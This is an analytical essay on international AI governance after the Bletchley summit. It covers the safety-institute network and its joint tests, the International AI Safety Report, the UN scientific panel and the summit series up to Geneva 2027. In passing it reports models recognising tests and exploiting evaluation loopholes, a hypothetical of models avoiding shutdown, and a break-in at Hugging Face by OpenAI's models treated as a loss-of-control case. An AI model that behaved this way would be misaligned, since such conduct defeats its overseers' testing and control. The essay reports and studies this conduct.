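The findings about the judge models are more useful. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. A government that relied on such a judge alone would tend to overestimate how safe agents are.

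In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models on the same sets of security puzzles and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the testers' virtual machines in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have underestimated the agents' abilities. Such faults could also cause two countries to get different results for the same model.

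Members said their main aim in this exercise was to improve testing methods. None of the three exercises is known to have included an unreleased model, so they were separate from the pre-deployment testing Sunak had promised.

### Which members could run the tests

There is little public data for comparing the members' staff and budgets. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million, while ABC News (2026) described the American body as "tiny" in November. The best available comparison is Adan and colleagues' account of each member's work in the joint tests, which they pieced together from the published reports.

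| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Gave advice | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Co-led and ran tests | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a test and analysed | Ran tests |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated and analysed | Ran tests |
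| EU | Not recorded | Gave advice | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Analysed | Wrote tasks, translated and analysed |

Only Singapore and Britain led all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own software, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring.

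Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not make a country able to run one. A lack of money does not fully explain why some members did not run models, since Canada did not run them either. The reports may also have left out some of the smaller members' work, and members may have chosen their roles.

The network has no legal powers, and its mission statement did not create a central staff or budget. Among its members, the British and American institutes rely on companies' cooperation, while the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI law.

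### What the new names changed

Britain was the first to drop the word "safety". On 14 February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse, such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

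The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks to security (Kyle, 2025). Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* pointed out that the institute's stated aim in 2023 had been to explore "all the risks". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's focus, and he saw no clear plan for anyone else to deal with it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the closer ties with defence and warned that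 using frontier AI in defence could itself endanger national security.

The announcement focused on weapons, hacking and crime, and did not mention loss of control, one of Bletchley's two main subjects. But the institute kept studying loss of control, including in its July 2026 tests of agents.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and look for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included assessing rival countries' AI, including for hidden backdoors, and protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its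 listed duties did not include work on loss of control or on harms to society such as bias.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission had continued under another name. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie was right that testing continued, but Carvao's argument better fits the institute's new international role, since it now had to resist other countries' rules as well as work with their testers.

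The institute has been unstable since then. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Bennet reported that the head of its parent agency would stand in (*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). By November, the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

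The institute still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The White House had also asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Other governments may find the institute's results harder to trust if they think politicians can influence them.

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the network's purpose as building a shared scientific understanding and developing recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. It linked this work to public trust and the adoption of AI but did not mention risk, whereas the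 2024 mission statement had promised to "minimize harm".

### The guidance of July 2026

In July 2026, members of the network, whose new name is abbreviated to NAAIMES, met in Seoul and presented its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote it for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

The document covers tests that a computer can score, such as multiple-choice questions. It advises testers to define what the test is meant to measure, then choose an existing set of questions and check its quality. A test is of little use for comparing the best models if they all get nearly full marks, and the scores may be misleading if a model saw the questions during training. Testers should also try different prompts and settings, because a model may be able to do more than its first results suggest. Finally, people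 should check a sample of the automated scores. The network's experience with lenient judge models supports this advice.

This guidance is sensible but narrow. It does not cover red teaming, tests of agents, human uplift studies, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which the founders had given as an example of the shared approaches they wanted to develop. A government would need several of the excluded methods to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would ignore its instructions.

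Members are still working on these subjects. They said in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that they would look next at agents in particular. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean institutes of whether agents leak data in everyday office and customer-service work.

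### Did the network survive or lose its purpose?

One explanation for the changes is that the network narrowed its work to keep the United States in, and the timing is consistent with this. American testers were absent from the exercise published in July 2025, five months after JD Vance's speech in Paris. In December the US institute hosted the San Diego meeting at which members confirmed the new name. British officials attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, so the role of American pressure remains a guess.

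The United States found the new version useful. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US institute's parent agency, credited the institute with founding the network and said that American participation would promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The July guidance also built on an American draft.

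Defenders of the change could add that the joint tests had always been mainly about methods. Governments need reliable measurements before they can compare evidence of danger, and the faulty virtual machines showed that governments still lacked them.

A critic would say that the tests were supposed to help people judge whether AI could cause real harm. In February 2026, the network's members listed their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, but they left open whether testers should use a "risk model", an account of how the thing they measure could lead to such harm. Without one, a test might show that one AI model knows more chemistry than another, but not whether either would help a poisoner.

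The critic describes the network in late 2026 more accurately. Its members can still look for dangerous capabilities at home, as the UK institute does, but they have not published a joint test since July 2025. Membership also did not protect British testers' access to new American models in September 2026. The network still has some value because testers in ten governments know one another and could take up the harder subjects again, starting with their planned work on agents.

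### Did Bletchley lead to a new international institution?

Some people had expected the summit to lead to an international body for AI, but when it closed it had produced only two national institutes. Heim counted these as the beginnings of international ones. That was generous at the time, but it looks fairer now that both belong to a network that grew out of the summit.

People who expected some kind of new international institution were partly right. The network does some of what participants in the GovAI workshop had imagined, such as joint research and early work on standards. But it cannot inspect companies, make rules or settle disputes, so it is not the institution for governing AI that Manifold's traders had given a 6% chance.

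Matt Clifford predicted that most countries would want their own ability to evaluate frontier models. That was closer to what happened than Sunak's early idea of a shared institute. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, nine belong to the network in their own right and five more are EU members that the AI Office covers, for a total of 14, or half. Others may have wanted a testing institute without building one, or may have built one outside the network.

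The members' futures also depend on their own governments. Lutnick renamed the US institute and gave it new tasks by announcement. In June 2026 the US House science committee advanced a bill to establish the institute in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a later administration to close the institute.

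## Did AI get its own version of the climate science panel?

By December 2026 governments had two regular scientific assessments of AI that partly resemble those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio's team has published two full editions. The United Nations appointed a separate panel of 40 experts in February 2026, with Bengio as co-chair. Like the IPCC, both groups summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. But governments don't approve what they write, and there are few signs so far that governments act on it. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report and voted against the UN panel.

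### How the climate panel divides the work

At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts weigh the evidence and write the reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Government approval gives a finding political weight, because a government that has accepted a statement about rising temperatures in front of all the others will find it awkward to call it alarmist later. But an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

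In October 2023, Sunak and Chatham House each borrowed only part of this model, and neither proposed that governments approve the text. Sunak wanted governments to nominate the experts. Chatham House imagined an independent body of experts, and acknowledged critics' complaints that the IPCC was slow and its work non-binding.

### Who controls the Bletchley report

Officials published the rules for Bengio's report in February 2024. The rules were inspired by practice at bodies such as the IPCC, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*.

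The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out these rules. The chair, Bengio, picks the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Countries nominate representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each edition to comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to get the panel's members to agree. If the members can't agree, he decides, and those who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix.

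Governments therefore have much less power than they do at the IPCC. If the writers concluded that some AI models try to avoid being shut down, and one government thought this was exaggerated, its nominee in Bengio's process could ask for a footnote. At the IPCC, its delegates could delay the summary while they argued over the sentence.

The advisers on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* came from academia, industry and government. China nominated a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan a Sony executive, Britain and Canada government science advisers, and the United States a lawyer from its Commerce Department. The advisers were also expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

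The UK institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio belongs to. British officials therefore do much of the report's administration, though its advice comes from many countries.

### Two editions and an American refusal

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, ahead of the Seoul summit, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". The team tried to separate the points experts agreed on from those still in dispute.

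The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. About 100 experts worked on it, with advisers from 30 countries including the United States and China, according to Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. The report sorted the risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions such as bias or loss of control, and wider effects such as job losses or damage to the environment. It admitted that its contributors still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major" about AI's abilities, its risks and how to reduce them.

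AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up with, so Bengio's team issued two shorter updates before the next full edition, the first in October 2025.

The second edition followed in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio had 91 co-authors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

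The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that testing before release, Bletchley's other main project, had become less reliable. Models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Still, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

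Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers for this edition, but the United States did not. American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, Bengio confirmed. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The US government may have disliked the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from international arrangements, as it did from the World Health Organization that January.

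The refusal did not stop publication, which is an advantage of Bengio's process. If governments had needed to approve the summary, the United States could have delayed it or demanded changes. Researchers from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed it.

### The United Nations sets up its own panel

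Before the Bletchley summit ended, the UN had convened its own temporary advisory body on AI, which the UK government mentioned in its 2 November 2023 statement commissioning Bengio's report. In 2024 that body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the UN.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its members began three-year terms on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

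The 40 members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from any government. They include two Americans, despite Washington's vote, and two people from China. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Governments had argued over how much influence they should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted a way to guide it and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed anything that might let governments interfere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested letting a separate Advisory Council revise and approve the reports, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. This would have made the panel more like the IPCC, but the experts got full control over what they published.

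The members first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report in about three months, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published it in July, in time for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Its central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The experts saw no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also covered subjects well beyond safety, including education, children's rights and the economy, but the UN resolution does not let them study military uses of AI. By their figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%.

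The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may also publish short briefs when something urgent happens. It released its first on 21 September, about that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

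### Does the UN panel make the Bletchley report unnecessary?

Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition partly to complement the UN panel's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, and focused on risks from the most capable AI.

The two bodies still overlap a good deal. Both cover loss of control, cyberattacks and jobs, and the UN brief on Hugging Face dealt with the kind of danger the Bletchley report was meant to assess.

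They also share people. Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated to Bengio's advisory panel, sits on the UN panel, as do two of Bengio's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the advisory panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. These connections should make it easier to divide the work, but when the two groups agree, governments should not treat their conclusions as fully independent.

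The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world. Its report cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not involved in major discussions of AI governance. Bengio's report has a narrower focus and more experience behind it. The UN panel has not replaced it so far, but governments may ask whether they need both once the panel publishes its next annual report, due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

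### Has anyone acted on the findings?

The Bletchley report has influenced other experts. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition repeatedly and uses one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is that governments that act early may choose the wrong rules, but those that wait for firm evidence may act too late to prevent harm.

Some officials have paid attention too. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and the Australian government presents the edition's findings on its page *International AI safety report 2026*. In July 2026, participants in a discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarised thought that views on AI risk were converging across international meetings, partly because of the Bletchley and UN reports.

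It is harder to find decisions that governments made because of the report. The best place to look is the summit texts, since Britain commissioned the report partly to inform the summits. Days after the interim version came out, ministers in Seoul agreed on a more detailed warning than the one at Bletchley. The report may have helped, though officials and companies were already discussing the same dangers.

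The later summits suggest that the International AI Safety Report had little influence on governments. Its first full edition came out just before the Paris summit, where governments signed a statement that mentioned no severe risk. A year later, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted in his foreword the report's material on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the declaration from the summit his government then hosted in New Delhi did not contain the word "risk".

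Company policies are also weak evidence, because many of the companies with safety frameworks had promised in Seoul to publish them, before the first full edition existed.

This is partly because Bengio's team is allowed to describe ways to reduce a risk but not to tell governments which to choose. He accepted this division of labour in *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview for the launch of the second edition, saying the ball was "in policymakers' hands".

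### Complaints about speed and independence

Even a yearly report can go out of date quickly. The UN panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between one annual report and the next, and more than a thousand times longer over a six-year IPCC cycle. The updates and briefs help, but the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the UN briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

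Critics have also questioned the UN panel's independence. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel took money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology industry. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued for publishing each member's interests individually. That would be stricter than the practice at the IPCC, where a committee reviews disclosures in confidence.

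Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the preliminary report's definition of AI left out the people who design and train the systems. He feared that governments would copy this omission into their policies. But the experts wrote elsewhere in the report that design and deployment decisions were the main causes of harm, so his objection is stronger against the definition than against the whole report.

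### How close are they to the IPCC?

| Feature | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing people | Nominate experts | Nominate advisers; the chair picks the writers | Appoint all 40 members through the General Assembly |
| Control of the text | Experts write; governments approve the summary | The chair and writers decide | The panel decides |
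| Timing | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year between full editions, with updates | Annual, with extra briefs |
| Subject | Climate change | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI outside the military |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

The largest difference is that governments approve the climate panel's reports but not the Bletchley report. Requiring their approval would make the findings harder for them to ignore, but two drawbacks weaken the case for it. A yearly schedule would leave little room for long negotiations over wording, and in 2026 the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would have had a chance to obstruct the report.

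Oxford researcher Robert Trager said in November 2023 that the Bletchley report could play a role similar to the IPCC's. By December 2026 it had partly done so. Experts nominated by 29 countries advise on the report, and other scientists rely on it. But the United States has stopped supporting it, and there is little evidence that governments have based decisions on its findings.

Chatham House forecast that the UK institute could be the forerunner of an independent body like the IPCC. It was too early to judge this when the summit closed, but by December 2026 the forecast had partly come true, in a weak form. The institute helps run an international scientific assessment, but the UN panel is closer to the body Chatham House described, and that panel grew out of the UN's own work.

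## Did the summit become a permanent international process?

Governments have kept holding summits since Bletchley, but the series still has no secretariat, fixed date or agreed subject. South Korea, France and India each hosted a summit between May 2024 and February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. Each host has largely decided what to discuss, and since Seoul the hosts have mostly chosen subjects other than severe risk.

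### What "permanent" would require

A series of summits can last for years on goodwill, as long as some government is always willing to pay for the next one. A permanent process would need more than that:

- a regular date, so that governments and companies can plan their work around it;
- a next host, chosen before the current summit ends;
- a secretariat, meaning a standing office that keeps the records and helps every host;
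- a stable agenda, so that each summit takes up the questions the last one left open;
- follow-up, in which somebody checks whether participants kept their earlier promises.

When Bletchley closed, governments had only the next host, or rather the next two.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 was the most like Bletchley. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) says that South Korea and Britain organised it together and kept the earlier format. Ministers from roughly the same countries met for a day, and a smaller group of leaders talked online. The leaders added innovation and inclusion to safety as aims, but severe risk remained a main subject. The practical results were the companies' safety commitments and the plan for the institute network.

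Seoul also attracted less attention than Bletchley. In 2025, the Swiss ministries responsible for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) reviewed the series while considering whether to host a summit. Their draft cabinet papers, published as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), describe the Seoul meeting as smaller, with lower-ranking guests.

France had different aims for its AI Action Summit in February 2025. In the Swiss ministries' view, it wanted to encourage uses of AI in the public interest and to present itself as a centre of innovation. Velasco and colleagues wrote beforehand that more than 90 countries were expected, about three times as many as at Bletchley. The programme included the future of work, as well as innovation and culture. Much of the talk was about what AI could do for medicine, farming and the climate.

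The most visible result of the Paris summit was promised investment in AI. Governments tried to outbid one another with pledges worth hundreds of billions, according to the Swiss departments UVEK and EDA. Their officials thought Paris had raised the summits to a new level of importance, and they did not regard the change of subject as a failure.

India organised its February 2026 meeting, the AI Impact Summit, around the themes of people, progress and planet. It wanted everyone in the world to benefit from AI, and the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider welcomed that aim in his closing-day speech (Schneider 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). The Swiss ministries had noted that, apart from India, few developing countries took part in the first three summits. In New Delhi, 90 countries endorsed the final declaration, which was voluntary. The clearest practical decision was where to meet next.

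None of the three themes of India's summit was about severe risk. Themes are only a rough guide to a programme, though, because speakers can raise dangers under almost any of them, and the institute network also planned to meet there.

The table checks the later summits against the five requirements.

| Requirement | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Geneva, 2027 (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
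| Regular date: time since the last summit | 6½ months | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Next host | France | India | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates |
| Secretariat | None | None | None | None |
| Main subjects | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Public-interest uses and investment | Access to AI's benefits | Prosperity and trustworthy use |
| Follow-up | Ministers made the Bletchley warning more precise | Many companies published safety frameworks; governments left out the thresholds | The declaration did not return to severe risk | Switzerland says it will build on earlier results |

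The series has been most successful at finding hosts. Its schedule is its biggest weakness, because the gap between summits has grown every time while AI has been advancing faster. A company could release several generations of models between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

The Seoul summit was the best example of follow-up, because companies and ministers both set themselves tasks to complete by the Paris summit. Most of the companies completed theirs, some of them a little late. But no standing office existed to ask governments what had happened to their work on thresholds.

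### Why "safety" left the title

The word "safety" was dropped from the summit's title in Seoul, when Joe Biden was still US president and Britain was co-host. France had also chosen the name "AI Action Summit" before JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety, so his speech is not grounds for blaming the United States for the change.

The hosts' interests explain more of the change. Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's focus had largely followed its host's national priorities. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety, so he held a safety summit. France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI, so neither had much reason to keep the name "AI Safety Summit". There was also a fair argument for changing the name because, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, a meeting only about the dangers of advanced AI can seem too negative to countries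 hoping to benefit from it.

American politics probably affected what governments could agree on more than what the summits were called. Vance's speech made it harder to revive AI safety as a subject in Paris, but the organisers had already moved away from it.

Ministers in Seoul issued the most precise warning of the summit series at a meeting without "safety" in its name, so a summit's title isn't a reliable guide to its contents.

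### The Oxford proposal for a formal structure

Velasco and colleagues published their paper through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors included Bengio, Robert Trager, several Chinese experts and a researcher at Google DeepMind, though they did not all agree with every recommendation. Organisers of the earlier summits had also contributed at a workshop.

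The paper argued that improvisation had worked well at first. A prime minister who can shape a summit around national interests has a reason to put effort into it, and a leader's personal involvement helps get promises from other governments and companies. But the next leader may care about something else, and later hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in AI safety.

The paper proposed splitting each summit into two tracks to keep the advantages of a strong host without losing the original subject. In one, a core group would discuss how to govern the most advanced AI, and leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. In the other, a much larger group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public, and the host would set the agenda.

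The paper suggested 15 countries and the EU as possible members of the core group, including the United States, China, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. It proposed choosing them by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their experts, and whether they had legal authority over leading developers.

The rest of the plan was meant to provide continuity:

- A small permanent staff would work with a team appointed by each host.
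- Regions would take turns, and core members within a region would bid to host, with a decision two years in advance.
- The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika".
- A committee of core members would keep a plan covering several years and set the agenda on advanced AI.
- Summits would take place every year, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to check progress on earlier promises.

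Under this plan, the staff would have recorded the ministers' agreement in Seoul to propose thresholds for dangerous models. An interim meeting would have reviewed drafts of the thresholds, and the committee would have put the results on the agenda in Paris. The French president could still have held an investment conference alongside the summit.

The paper also discussed several drawbacks of the plan. Core membership could look like a few powerful countries deciding for everyone else. Governments would have to give up some control and pay for the staff. Some countries might also distrust whoever ran the office. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, so it might not trust an office there. If the rules became too rigid, leaders might lose the interest that had made the first summits possible.

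### What governments adopted

By 2025 governments had adopted something like the troika. UVEK and EDA wrote that there was no formal procedure for choosing a host, but that the previous, current and next hosts had begun to coordinate informally. This is hard to attribute to the Oxford paper, since other groups of governments, such as the G20, already worked the same way.

Governments have also come close to giving the two years' notice of who will host. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), the United Arab Emirates was already set to host in 2028 when the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host in 2027.

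The summit series did not adopt a core group with its own agenda, a steering committee or a permanent staff, which would have protected its original focus on AI safety. Swiss ministries are preparing the Geneva summit.

Switzerland's bid to host the 2027 summit shows how the informal system works. Switzerland first expressed interest at Bletchley, and its officials had been in contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) declared in June 2025 that the government wanted to host. In December 2025, two months before the New Delhi summit, India had still not given an official answer, and other countries were also competing to host.

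Because the decision was effectively India's, the Swiss ministries tried to make a good impression. They helped chair one of India's working groups and budgeted 130,000 Swiss francs to win the summit, including money for an exhibition stand and an event in New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that the government confirmed its bid in January 2026 but left the final decision to the Indian summit.

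Switzerland might not have been able to bid under the Oxford plan, because only core members could host and it wasn't among those suggested. But the paper also recommended neutral venues that both American and Chinese officials would be willing to visit, and Geneva fits that description well.

### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The Swiss Federal Council set out its plans in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (12 August 2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate the work. She led CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has experience of getting many governments to pay for and run something together.

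The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "safe" is back in the programme, but safe use is a wider and vaguer subject than the one at Bletchley. It covers both a hospital checking a diagnostic tool and a government worried about a model that could help someone make a virus. The organisers have left the plan open to new developments, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

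The main event will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre. Earlier plans described a two-day summit and a week of events around it, with more than 10,000 participants in total. The draft budget covered lunches for about 2,200 people. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can also join a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva".

Switzerland expects to spend about 6 million francs on the main event. The Swiss ministries estimated that Britain had spent around 43 million francs on Bletchley, and France €13 million on Paris, excluding security. Geneva will be cheaper partly because the city already has conference facilities and diplomats from most countries. The ministries also proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government, which would save several million francs.

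The saving could weaken the summit. The ministries pointed out that Bletchley and Paris, which leaders attended, had drawn far more attention than Seoul. But Seoul produced stronger results than Paris, so a well-prepared summit can still achieve something without many leaders in the room.

The draft budget allotted a fairly small share to preparation, with 85,000 francs for about five working groups, compared with 575,000 for communications and publicity. These figures exclude most of the officials' own time. Each group would meet online and once in person, but was supposed to produce concrete results, such as declarations or agreements, before the summit began. That is a lot to accomplish with only one in-person meeting.

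Sponsors are expected to cover part of the cost. Under the draft terms, a company or other body that paid at least 250,000 francs would get a seat on a panel in the official programme. The government said in August that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. The panel seats are consistent with that, since a panel speaker doesn't control the agenda, but sponsors would still get a public platform that others could not buy.

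### The warning about a group photo

Switzerland had not decided on a focus for its summit when it won the bid to host. Schneider said in New Delhi that his government would build on the four earlier summits and try not to duplicate other organisations' work. Contributors to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a consultation published in April, then asked for practical tools that would remain useful after the summit.

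By October, members of parliament from every parliamentary group were asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit (Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). In a column on 25 November, the Green MP Gerhard Andrey warned that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey, 2026, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*). Sunak's critics had made a similar complaint in 2023 about "government by photo op".

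Andrey demanded that countries agree on an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as they already have for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. Andrey also demanded standards and independent testing, because AI companies still do most of the testing of their own models.

He had Swiss examples in mind for both. Banking regulators from around the world have met in Basel for decades to negotiate rules for the largest banks, and he thought Geneva could host similar negotiations on the most critical AI systems. He also thought a Swiss cybersecurity testing institute could become an independent examiner of AI whose findings other countries trusted. These proposals are much closer to Bletchley's subject than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations.

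The government asked parliament to accept the cross-party motion, and Andrey thought the government had become more ambitious after some initial hesitation. But it opposed another motion, from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), they wanted Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government said it shared some of their concerns.

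This fits what Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, had said in July. According to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026), he wanted international rules for AI, but with as lean a framework as possible.

Schneider had given a reason to be cautious about any single treaty. He compared AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of separate rules for vehicles, machines, roads and drivers, more than any one institution could handle. The comparison works well for most uses of AI, but it also offers an argument for Andrey's position. Schneider observed that countries have harmonised their rules more for aeroplanes than for cars, which people mostly use locally. The most powerful AI models cross borders even more easily than aeroplanes.

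### Does the UN now do the same job?

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is nearly twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The UN plans another AI meeting for May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

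The two processes cover many of the same topics. Rösti told the UN meeting that countries should put people at the centre of AI governance, base it on human rights and recognise threats such as arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. He also said that Switzerland wanted developing countries to have a share in AI and would argue for this at its own summit in 2027.

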